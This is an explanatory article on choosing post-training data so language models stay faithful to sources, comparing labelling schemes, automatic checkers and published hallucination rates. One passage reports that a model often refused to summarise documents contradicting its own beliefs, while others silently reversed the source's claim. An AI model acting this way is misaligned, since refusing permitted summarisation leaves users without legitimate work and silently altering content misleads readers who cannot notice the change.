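# Choosing post-training data so that language models give faithful answers

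## What is being curated, and what should an answer be faithful to?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. A base model contains a lot of information about the world but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is a later, much smaller round of training that makes the model answer. Curating post-training data means deciding which examples go into that round, and in what form.

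The plainest kind of example is a prompt with a gold answer, a reference answer that a person or a stronger model has written. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce the gold answer token by token. For a prompt x and a gold answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the model's weights θ so as to raise the sum

Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x),

which is the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in this sum depends on whether a token belongs to a well-sourced statement or to one that the annotator made up. Both get the same push, so any check on the content has to come before training starts. The data sets are often small enough to make such a check practical: Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned models on just 3,468 prompts from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection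 of conversations.

A model also learns more than facts from a gold answer. Becker and colleagues write that SFT shapes when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it presents its claims, and that the model picks up these habits together with the facts. A curator who corrects the facts in an answer therefore also changes its manner, intentionally or not. If the curator cuts every doubtful claim from several thousand answers, for example, the model trained on them may well become terse.

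Preference pairs carry less information per example. Each consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without training a separate model to predict rewards. Because the label only compares the two answers, the chosen one can contain an invented detail and still be the better of the two. DPO will then raise the probability of that detail along with the rest of the answer.

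Reward data can consist of prompts and a scoring procedure, without any answers. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a second model trained on human rankings, or a program that checks the result of a sum. The open model families Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were trained with SFT, then DPO, then program-checked rewards. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints from between these stages to see at which stage particular habits arise.

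### What a curator can do to an example

Suppose that a training prompt contains a short museum leaflet and asks for a summary. According to the leaflet the museum opened in 1931 and entry is free on Sundays. The gold answer has both facts and adds that the museum draws 200,000 visitors a year, a figure that appears nowhere in the leaflet. A curator has several options:

- Keep the example as it stands, perhaps because the figure is correct and the curator cares only about truth.
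- Drop the example, prompt and answer together.
- Cut the claim about visitors and leave the other two in place.
- Rewrite the answer, by giving a writer or a model the two sourced facts and asking for a fresh summary.
- Relabel it. If the answer sits in a preference pair as the chosen one, against a shorter summary without the figure, swap the labels.
- Reweight it, so that it counts for a quarter as much in training, or so that better examples come up three times as often.

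Dropping an example loses a usable prompt. Cutting its unsupported claims can leave the answer incomplete, and when too little is left to address the prompt, the rewriting model that Becker and colleagues use may return a refusal instead. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) suggest as future work that curators could leave the answer unchanged, search for passages that support those claims, and add the passages to the prompt.

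Before applying any operation, someone has to decide that something is wrong with the visitor figure, which requires a unit to judge and a standard to judge it by.

### Claims and entailment

Whole answers are hard to judge because most are partly right, so researchers split them into atomic claims, short statements that can be checked one at a time. The museum answer makes three claims, about the opening year, the free Sundays and the visitor count. Thulke and colleagues follow a common procedure. They prompt a language model (GPT-4o in their case) to split the answer, then gather the evidence relevant to each claim and ask the model whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score is the percentage of claims that are supported, so the museum answer would get 67%.

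The relation under test is entailment. A text entails a claim when the text, if true, makes the claim true. In logical notation, D ⊨ s means that document D entails statement s. Entailment does not depend on whether the document is actually true.

A claim can fail this test because the document entails its negation (D ⊨ ¬s) or because the document settles the matter neither way. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a survey that predates the current generation of chatbots, illustrates the difference with a passage reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the regulator *rejected* the vaccine contradicts the passage. Another summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which is true but neither supported nor contradicted by the passage. The scoring that Thulke and colleagues use labels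 both errors "not supported". That is fine for measurement, but a curator may want to distinguish them in order to correct contradictions and remove unsupported additions.

Some claims follow from the document only with outside knowledge, and human annotators disagree about whether those claims are faithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts them in a separate class.

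Published faithfulness rates also depend on the unit being counted. If a model gave twenty-claim answers and each claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, 95% of its claims would be supported on average, but only about 36% of its answers would be free of unsupported claims.

### The source, the world and the model's memory

A curator can check claims against the text in the prompt, against the world, or against what the base model can already recall. People use "faithful" loosely for all three.

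Thulke and colleagues define faithfulness for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages from a document collection and places them in the prompt. A response is faithful to the retrieved passages K if it does not contradict K and contains no information that is absent from K. This is source faithfulness, so the museum's visitor count breaks the second condition even if it is correct.

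Factuality is whether a response's claims are true, regardless of whether the prompt contains a source. To measure it, Thulke and colleagues assume that the knowledge base contains the relevant world knowledge, so a response counts as factual when it is faithful to the knowledge base as a whole. They then measure faithfulness and factuality the same way, except that they check faithfulness against the passages in the prompt and factuality against the results of a new knowledge base search for each claim. They treat the factuality figure as a lower bound because the search sometimes misses evidence for true claims.

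Under this definition, a source-faithful answer can never be false, provided the knowledge base does not contradict itself. The passages come from the knowledge base, so any answer faithful to them is also faithful to it. That may be a tolerable simplification for their system, which searches climate-panel reports and scientific papers. Ding and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that the document and world knowledge do not conflict. But users often paste wrong documents into prompts, and an answer that is faithful to a wrong document can be false.

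Knowledge alignment is the odd one out, because it concerns the training answer and a particular base model. Becker and colleagues write C(R | P) for the set of atomic claims in an answer R that the prompt P does not already supply, in other words the claims that the model must produce from memory. They write K(M_base) for the base model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights without a source. (This K has nothing to do with the retrieved passages K.) A curated answer R* is aligned when

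C(R* | P) ⊆ K(M_base),

that is, when every claim the answer demands from memory is one that the base model already has. The claims include knowledge that never surfaces in the text: a gold answer to "write a haiku" requires the three-line form and its syllable counts. Nobody can read K(M_base) off the weights, so in practice "the model knows this" means that the model passes some stated recall test, such as giving the same fact in reply to several differently worded questions.

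### A worked case

In this invented example, the targets disagree. A document in the prompt gives 1974 as the year a plant opened. The plant actually opened in 1972, which the base model reliably recalls. The plant also cost $40 million, but the document omits the cost and the model cannot recall it. The last column of the table concerns what the model could state without the document.

| Answer | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | Can the base model recall it? |
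|---|---|---|---|
| The plant opened in 1974. | Yes | No | No |
| The plant opened in 1972. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The document gives 1974 as the opening year. | Yes | Yes | Nothing to recall |
| The document gives 1974, but the plant opened in 1972. | Only the first half | Yes | Yes |
| The plant opened in the 1970s. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The plant cost $40 million. | No | Yes | No |
| The plant opened in 1968. | No | No | No |

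If a source gives the year of an event as 1974 but the correct year is 1972, an annotator judging faithfulness to the source will prefer the answer "1974", while one judging factuality will prefer "1972". Both annotators have done their job correctly, but their training signals cancel if a developer pools their preference pairs. Filtering creates the same conflict, because a fact-checker would remove the "1974" example that a summarisation team most wants to keep.

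The attributed answer, "the document gives 1974", passes every test because its claim about the document is true, but it may still leave a reader believing that the plant opened in 1974. "The 1970s" also passes but tells the reader less. An abstention such as "I don't know when it opened" would pass too, because it makes no claim about the plant, even though the document plainly offers an answer. None of these targets measures usefulness, so a curator who optimises hard for any of them will drift towards vague and empty answers unless something else prevents it.

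Even people who agree on what an answer should be faithful to disagree about how to score one that reports 1974 and then corrects it. Under strict claim counting, it gets half marks. Zahraei and colleagues are more lenient about some versions. They define faithfulness as following the input *or* explicitly stating when the model does not, so their scoring accepts a full report of the source with a separate, clearly marked disclaimer, but not a partial summary that ends in a "however" and the model's own correction. They worry most about a summary that silently reverses the source's claim, leaving the reader no way to notice.

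The last column is complicated by how Becker and colleagues define their set C(R | P), which excludes whatever the prompt supplies. When the prompt includes the document, the model doesn't need to recall "1974" from memory, so that answer counts as aligned by default. The base model's belief in 1972 matters only when a training example asks the question without the document.

### Which target for which task

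Summaries should aim for source faithfulness, because someone who asks for a summary wants to learn what is in the document, mistakes included. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of a program that extracts clinical notes. It should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. In 2022, Li and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the input contains everything the output needs. If it does, as in summarising or translation, the output is checked against the input. When the output has to contain more than the input, as when a program writes a news article from a prompt, it is checked against the world.

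Adding true facts that the source does not contain is much easier to justify in a finished summary than in a training example. Li and colleagues report that in earlier work on summarisers, more than half of the names and other entities that the source did not support were nevertheless factual, and that such additions can give useful background. But although an annotator may have looked up the extra fact, the training example does not show the lookup. It trains the model to give answers that contain more than their source, and on the next document the model can only supply the extra material from memory.

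When there is no source, an answer can only be faithful to the facts, so factuality is the obvious target. RAG is an intermediate case. Thulke and colleagues argue that source faithfulness matters even more than factuality in RAG, because models are unreliable on rare facts and a reader can verify an answer that stays within its passages. Their argument depends on the quality of the collection, so it is more convincing for climate reports than for the open web.

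Knowledge alignment is not a goal in the same sense, because no user is better off merely because an answer agrees with what a base model absorbed in pre-training. Becker and colleagues aim to shrink what they call the hallucination zone, G(M) \ W, where G(M) is the set of factual claims a model may generate after instruction tuning and W is real-world knowledge. Yet their condition on training answers refers only to K(M_base), not to W. An empirical premise links the condition to the aim: gold answers that require facts the model lacks train it to guess, and a model that habitually guesses produces more falsehoods. If the premise holds, alignment improves factuality, but not in every case, because K(M_base) can contain false beliefs. Had the base model in the worked case recalled 1974, an aligned answer to a question without a document would have been wrong, and a fact-checker would have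 had to catch it.

Whether an answer is aligned also depends on the model. "The plant opened in 1972" is true regardless of the model, but it may be a known claim for one base model and an unknown claim for a smaller one. A data set aligned to one model therefore needs a new check before it is used to train another.

Researchers also call a model's stated reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can give a true, well-sourced answer with a misleading account of how it got there, so this kind of faithfulness needs its own tests and training data.

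### How often current models add unsupported content

Published rates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to well over 50%, mostly because the tasks, units and judges differ. No measurement here covers a model released in autumn 2026.

Among the tests that put a source in the prompt, the one by Ding and colleagues has the most reliable labels. Two graduate students annotated 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, citing evidence from the document for each unfaithful label, and rechecked their labels wherever any of five language models disagreed. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences either contradicted the document or were supported by neither the document nor outside knowledge. The rate was 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On average across models, about another 9% of sentences needed outside knowledge to verify.

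Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, works at a larger scale and without human labels. It had models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, and used its own detector, HHEM, to pass or fail each summary. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed on more than 10% of summaries, and the then-new Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, failed on 3.3%. Vectara has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, and any mistakes its detector makes affect these numbers. Even so, its failure rates are, if anything, lower than the human labels imply. The summaries that Ding's annotators read averaged about five sentences. At an error rate of 6% per sentence, and assuming errors are independent, roughly a quarter of such summaries would contain at least one bad sentence.

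Newer models are not reliably better at keeping to a document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used automated judges to score long answers that had to rest solely on a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. On short factual questions without a source, however, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2%. The newer Gemini model was thirteen points better at recalling facts but five points worse at keeping to a document, a direct sign that the two targets need separate attention.

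The same seems to be true of specialised material. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical-trial summaries for different audiences, all three models tested regularly introduced claims that the annotator could not trace to the trial record. The finding rests on one annotator and 51 pairs of outputs, so it supports little beyond the conclusion that this happens often.

Source faithfulness is hardest in the setting of the worked case, where the model's knowledge conflicts with the document. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates, with one version making a claim that models tend to accept and the other making the opposite claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised the first kind faithfully about 99% of the time and the second kind 66.7% of the time, as judged by Qwen-2.5 32B. Claude's typical failure was to refuse to write the summary, while some other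 models reversed the claim without saying so. A checker that looks only for unsupported additions would miss the refusals.

When no source is supplied, how often a model hallucinates depends largely on how obscure the question is. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberately difficult test made of three-turn conversations about law, medical guidelines, research papers and code, with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim. Its judge, built on GPT-5-mini with web search, retrieved the cited documents and marked a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or did not support the claim. For code, it passed or failed each response as a whole. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. On research questions, search cut its rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had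 content that the evidence did not support. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of such content decisions, in a check of only ten responses. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate gets down to around 1% on LongFact, an older benchmark about well-documented topics.

Invented software packages are easier to check, because a package either exists or does not. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five recent models invented packages, based on about 40,000 generations from each. The share of mentioned packages that were fictitious ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The lowest rate in an earlier study of 2024 models was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo.

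## How do people decide whether a training answer is faithful?

Two careful annotators can label the same answer differently even when they check it against the same source. One may judge the answer as a whole while the other judges each sentence, or one may accept common knowledge as evidence while the other does not. A labelling procedure therefore has to specify in advance how much of the answer each label covers, what evidence is allowed, which labels are available and how to settle disagreements.

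### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a widely adopted standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

A statement has to make sense on its own before an annotator can check it against a source. In one example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator fills in the missing details from the conversation to get "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), so the annotator can calculate that he was 25, and the statement passes.

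Annotators work in two stages. They first see the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and say whether they can understand all of the answer. If they can, they then see the source and say whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial because it kept annotators strict about unclear answers. One unsupported detail or misleading wording is enough to fail the whole answer. Five annotators judge each answer, and the majority decides.

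On the support question, pairs of annotators gave the same rating 88–92% of the time, depending on the data set. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for conversations based on Wikipedia. But these annotators had shared training and feedback. When two of the paper's authors labelled 50 examples from each of two data sets, alpha between the annotators and the authors' consensus was only 0.61 and 0.54. The authors tended to be stricter. Many disputes about chatbot answers were over names. For example, an answer might say that John Mayer created a charity fund when the matching sentence in the document calls the founder only "mayer".

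Rashkin and colleagues also applied the test to gold answers. Among those that annotators could understand, 91% passed in a data set of table descriptions, 88% in one of conversational questions, 54% in one of news summaries and 16% in one of Wikipedia conversations. The news summaries came from highlights that journalists had written to accompany their articles. One included the claim that Blackpool are bottom of their division, which isn't in the article. The people who wrote the Wikipedia conversations were free to add their own thoughts. Neither group was told to stay within the source, so human-written gold answers need the same check as generated ones.

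### How much may the reader know?

The generic hearer is an idealisation, since real annotators differ in what they know. Suppose a source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and an answer gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to make no assumptions beyond the text, but acknowledged that background and expertise would still affect such cases. They left users of the standard to decide which of these cases count as faithful.

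Ding and colleagues built VeriGray, the set of labelled summaries behind the human-checked error rates in the previous section, to make that line explicit. Their main example is a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the story, he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had six by 1986. A model summarized this as him winning the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but someone who doesn't follow golf couldn't verify it from the story. An annotator following the "according to" test could reasonably give either label.

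The VeriGray procedure is a decision tree applied to one sentence at a time:

1. Does the sentence state any fact? If not, the label is No-Fact.
2. Does the document, by itself, entail the sentence or its negation? If it entails the negation, the label is Contradicting.
3. If it entails the sentence, does it also contain an equivalent of every event, relation and state in the sentence? The answer separates Explicitly-Supported from Implicitly-Supported.
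4. If the document settles the matter neither way, does it entail the sentence once the annotator adds outside knowledge? If so, the label is Out-Dependent. Otherwise it is Fabricated.
5. If the sentence or the document has several plausible readings, annotators repeat the process for each. When the labels differ, they keep all of them and mark the sentence Ambiguous.

In the formal definitions, D is again the document and s is the sentence. E is external world knowledge, excluding knowledge of the language itself, which every annotator may use.

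| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, with an equivalent in D for every event, relation and state in s | A summary repeats the date on which a jet was shot down and the day its flight recorder was opened. |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | "Not the first time" that a city got a championship without a bidding process. The document mentions an earlier case but not those words. |
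| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | A fight is McGregor's eighth title defence. In the document it is Aldo's. |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and (E ∪ D) ⊭ s | A golfer's two holes-in-one tied a record. In the document, the record was the day's total of five. |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but (E ∪ D) ⊨ s | Nicklaus won the Masters six times. |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document dates the protests to 2007, but not the move. |

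The label "Fabricated" covers true statements for which the annotator's web search found no evidence, as well as inventions, so the word is harsher than its definition warrants. The definitions also assume that D and E never conflict. If a document gives the wrong year for an event, D and E contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Every sentence that the document leaves open would then count as Out-Dependent, however absurd. VeriGray is therefore a poor guide for labelling answers to documents with known mistakes.

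Ding and colleagues built the set from documents and summaries in the *FaithBench* benchmark (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), discarding the old labels and generating more summaries with newer models. Two graduate students labelled the resulting 2,044 sentences after passing a quiz on hard cases. Their software highlighted passages likely to be relevant to each sentence and blocked any label inconsistent with the annotator's answers to the intermediate questions. An Out-Dependent label required a link to a reliable outside source. A second annotator then reviewed each label, which catches mistakes but doesn't measure agreement as independent labelling would.

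The final check by five language models skipped all sentences labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so the labels that make VeriGray distinctive received less scrutiny than the rest. Ding and colleagues also thank an outside reader for correcting dozens of errors, which shows how hard the task is even for specialists with a detailed rulebook.

Annotators labelled 61% of the sentences Explicitly-Supported and 13% Implicitly-Supported. About 15% were unfaithful, most of them Fabricated. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences made up 16% of GPT-5's sentences, so a curator who treats them as errors would reject 22% instead of the 6% that are clearly unfaithful.

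### Labelling spans

A sentence can be partly supported and partly invented, so some schemes have annotators mark the exact words at fault. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models instructed to rely on supplied material. The models answered questions from web passages, described businesses from their Yelp records and summarised news. Annotators labelled each unfaithful span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. For example, changing a restaurant's "no reservations" to "takes reservations" is an evident conflict, while changing "stir in onions" to "stir in cooked onions" adds subtle baseless information.

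Two people labelled each response independently, with a third review if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Annotators who flagged responses at random, at the data set's overall rate of 43%, would agree on about 51% of responses, so the agreement on responses is well above chance. It seems that people can agree that an answer has a problem and still disagree about which words to cut.

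Niu and colleagues counted any information that was not in the source as a hallucination, even if it might be true, but they tagged the possibly true cases so that others could apply a looser rule. These cases make up 13.5% of all marked spans and about a quarter to a third of those in question answering. Yelp records often leave a field blank, and models tended to treat a blank as "no". The annotators marked this as a hallucination too and tagged it separately. This rule mattered even more for GPT-4, where it accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in the model's business descriptions. Dropping it would have removed more than half of GPT-4's recorded errors on that task.

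*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that *RAGTruth*'s original labels differ from a refined version in 1,546 cases, and that the original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of these. Some of the added labels clearly mark errors that the original annotators missed. In one case, the source reports 100 sick people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew, but the model's answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". But more than half of the 3,540 added spans are unsupported generalisations or inferences stated as fact, and annotators with different rules would be expected to disagree about these. Some of the difference may therefore come from a stricter rule rather than carelessness by the original annotators.

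FaithBench also uses spans but has two labels for uncertain cases. "Benign" is for unsupported content that outside knowledge or reasoning backs up and that a reader would accept or welcome. "Questionable" is for content that people may classify differently. Ding and colleagues object that both definitions are subjective. The second does seem unworkable for a lone annotator, who has to guess how other people would classify the content.

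Some of the cases they re-examined are hard to label. One passage describes the shortlist in the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. All of FaithBench's annotators accepted this, but working out the year requires outside knowledge, so VeriGray labels it Out-Dependent. For the golf record in the table above, one of four annotators chose Benign and two chose Questionable, while Ding and colleagues label the sentence Fabricated.

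| Scheme | Unit | Treatment of outside knowledge | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS (Rashkin and colleagues) | Whole answer | Not allowed, but the limits are left to the reader | Majority of five trained annotators |
| VeriGray (Ding and colleagues) | Sentence | A separate class, with a cited source | One graduate student, then a second as reviewer |
| RAGTruth (Niu and colleagues) | Span | A hallucination, tagged if possibly true | Two annotators, with a third review for large differences |
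| FaithBench (Bao and colleagues) | Span | Benign if a reader would accept it | Several graduate students |

### One label for a whole answer

Whole-answer labels are cheaper than sentence or span labels, and many data sets have no other kind. Rashkin and colleagues chose them partly because two sentences can each be supported and still mislead together, for example by putting events in the wrong order. However, annotators may not fail a long answer for a single bad sentence, even though the definition requires it.

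Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared two ways of scoring a summary from verdicts on its sentences. They used four collections in which each summary had one human label, and had five language models judge every sentence. Taking the minimum of the verdicts is strict, so one unfaithful sentence gives the summary a 0. Taking the mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two faithful sentences out of three scores 0.67. The mean correlated better with the human labels for all five judges on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. With the most accurate judge, on the largest collection, the correlation was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum, so neither rule predicts the labels very well.

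Noisy judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the judges had to be to rule this out, and all five were accurate enough when checked against 492 hand-labelled sentences. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence or at least one sentence each. These were 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in one collection and 40% in another. An annotator confirmed 61 of 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged. The sample is small, and knowing that a sentence had been flagged might have swayed the annotator, but these look like real errors that the human labellers missed.

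A curator who filters by such labels will probably keep long answers that are mostly right but contain one or two invented claims. Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained on these answers may learn the same leniency, though they did not train any models to test this. Labelling each sentence first and then reading the answer as a whole would address both problems but cost more.

### Keep the background knowledge or drop it?

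A curator still has to decide what to do with a sentence labelled Out-Dependent. If the Nicklaus summary stays in the training set as a gold answer, fine-tuning trains the model to supply a connection that the document leaves out. The model probably remembers enough about golf to do this correctly, but the same habit could produce a confident mistake on a less familiar subject. Niu and colleagues give a similar reason for their strict rule, saying that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date.

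Dropping the sentence should teach the model to report strictly, writing that Nicklaus "collected his sixth green jacket" and leaving the reader to work out what that means. A strict standard also favors copying. Among the systems that Rashkin and colleagues tested on news, one that only extracted sentences from the article passed 99.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for one that wrote its own. A curator who kept only Explicitly-Supported sentences would push the model further toward copying.

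The Out-Dependent class includes both interpretations and added facts, which a curator might want to treat differently. Reading "green jacket" as a Masters win interprets something in the document, whereas dating the Booker shortlist to 2014 adds a fact. A curator choosing data for a general news summariser could reasonably keep the interpretation and drop the addition. For clinical notes, it would be safer to drop both.

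It also matters how much text a curator discards when one sentence fails. VeriGray summaries have about five sentences on average. If 9% of sentences are Out-Dependent, independently of one another, about 38% of summaries contain at least one. Discarding every affected summary would remove more than a third of the data, so a strict curator is better off rewriting those sentences in the document's own terms.

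### Sentences that state no fact

No document entails a greeting or a question such as "Would you like to learn more?", so a checker that marks everything not entailed as unsupported will penalise both. A curator who follows that checker will train a model that never greets anyone or asks a question. The formal AIS definition has the same limitation, because only a sentence that amounts to a complete statement can pass. Rashkin and colleagues accept that the standard does not suit commands or chit-chat.

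VeriGray's No-Fact class excludes such sentences from the count, which works well for greetings. But Ding and colleagues also put models' notes about their own summaries in this class, such as a remark that the summary leaves out Mo Farah's 2016 gold medal as irrelevant. They concede that the notes state facts but don't regard them as part of the summary. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in training data the note is part of the gold answer, so the model will learn to write notes like it.

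Opinions and personal remarks need more care because they often contain claims. In one of the Wikipedia conversations, a user asks whether the other speaker has been to Kentucky, and the gold answer begins "my parents are from kentucky!" A model trained on this small talk learns to claim that it has parents. Questions can also contain claims. A curator who exempted all questions would miss the unsupported figure in "Did you know that the museum draws 200,000 visitors a year?"

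## How do automatic checkers label training answers, and how often are they wrong?

Checking claims by hand is slow. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) needed about 100 seconds on average to check one claim against one short document. At that pace, one person would need more than 5,000 hours to check 10,000 training answers with 19 claims each. Curators therefore leave most of the labelling to software, and its mistakes carry over into the training data.

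### One answer, step by step

Most automatic checkers split an answer into atomic claims, find evidence for each claim, test the claim against that evidence and combine the verdicts into a score. In this invented example, the prompt contains the passage "Skerra lighthouse is a 31-metre tower. Its last keeper left in 1984." The gold answer is "The Skerra lighthouse is 31 metres tall, and Thomas Orr designed it. Its beam is a friendly wink across the bay. It has had no keeper since 1984."

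A good splitter extracts three claims and skips the friendly wink, which can't be proved or disproved. Only the evidence step depends on the target. The checker uses the passage to check source faithfulness and search results to check factuality. Suppose the search for Orr turns up a county history that names him as the designer.

| Claim | Tested against the passage | Tested against search results |
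|---|---|---|
| The Skerra lighthouse is 31 metres tall. | Supported | Supported |
| Thomas Orr designed the Skerra lighthouse. | Not supported | Supported |
| The Skerra lighthouse has had no keeper since 1984. | Supported, by a small inference | Supported |

The answer scores 67% for source faithfulness and 100% for factuality, using the same splitter and test. A curator who keeps only fully supported answers would reject it as a summary but accept it as a general-knowledge answer.

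Any step can go wrong. If the splitter keeps the wink as a claim, the source faithfulness score drops to 50%. If it leaves the last claim as "It has had no keeper since 1984", the search fails because "It" doesn't identify what to look for. The search might also miss the county history, and a strict checker might reject the inference about the keeper because the passage doesn't state that nobody replaced him.

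### Splitting instruction data

FActScore, a widely used metric from 2023, has a language model list every atomic fact in a text and then checks each one against Wikipedia. Its developers designed it for biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable facts. Data for a general assistant also includes advice, stories and opinions, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes two problems with the way FActScore splits such text into claims. It leaves pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", and it extracts every claim, including uncheckable and trivial ones. SAFE, a later metric that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, produced claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". No search will support the claim about the grandfather, so a strict filter would discard the whole answer, while trivial claims inflate the score.

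Song and colleagues instead built VeriScore, a metric that extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with enough detail to identify what it is about. The model that extracts the claims receives one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. In answers by GPT-4, VeriScore found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in replies to prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and 0.03 in short stories. This variation is the main reason to prefer VeriScore for general instruction data, where many sentences contain nothing to check. *VeriFastScore* (2025) ran VeriScore on responses to general prompts from the Tülu 3 collection to make labels for a faster checker. The accuracy figures for that checker measure its agreement with VeriScore, even where VeriScore is wrong.

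The human evidence for VeriScore's splitter is limited. Three raters compared the claims it extracted from 120 texts with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. The comparison didn't include FActScore, and the raters were told to favour the list with the least unverifiable content, the kind of list VeriScore was built to produce.

Checkers also have difficulty with hedged statements. The splitting prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) has the model extract the underlying factual claim from statements hedged with phrases such as "may be" and "could be". A checker using this prompt would probably treat "Orr may have designed it" much like "Orr designed it", so a filter built on it would give annotators no credit for admitting doubt.

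Splitting sentences into separate facts may not make the verdicts more accurate. Tang and colleagues tested checkers on single sentences, both whole and split into facts (typically two to four). They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, where guessing scores 50%. Splitting moved GPT-4 from 75.3% to 75.6% and their own best model from 74.7% to 73.3%, while multiplying the cost by two to four. A curator who plans to drop whole answers could reasonably check sentence by sentence, but cutting or rewriting a bad claim still requires knowing which claim it is.

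### When the search settles nothing

When a factuality checker labels a claim "not supported", the search was usually inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against up to ten Google results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3% and left 42% unresolved. VeriScore merges contradicted and unresolved claims into one "unsupported" label. Only about one in nine claims with that label had any evidence against them, even including those with conflicting search results. Some of the others were probably invented, and others were too vague to look up, such as a mention of "a systematic review" that didn't specify which one. A curator who deletes every unsupported claim will therefore mostly remove claims that could be true or false.

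### Entailment classifiers

The checkers that need the least compute are entailment classifiers, small models trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Given a source and a claim, a classifier estimates the probability that the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

*With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) found that such classifiers tend to reject harmless personal remarks. In one example, the source says that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes, and the reply begins "yes, i love american pancakes" before repeating the comparison. The human label is "faithful", although the source doesn't entail that the speaker loves pancakes. Steen and colleagues added such stock phrases to the classifier's training examples without changing the labels, which made it less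 likely to reject these replies. This tolerance is more useful for scoring a chatbot than for choosing its gold answers.

They also found that a high contradiction score is a more reliable sign of unfaithfulness than a low entailment score. Their starting classifier gave about 2,700 faithful texts an entailment score near zero and labelled almost all of them neutral. Nearly all the texts it labelled contradictory were unfaithful. A curator could therefore delete contradictions automatically and send neutral cases to a better checker.

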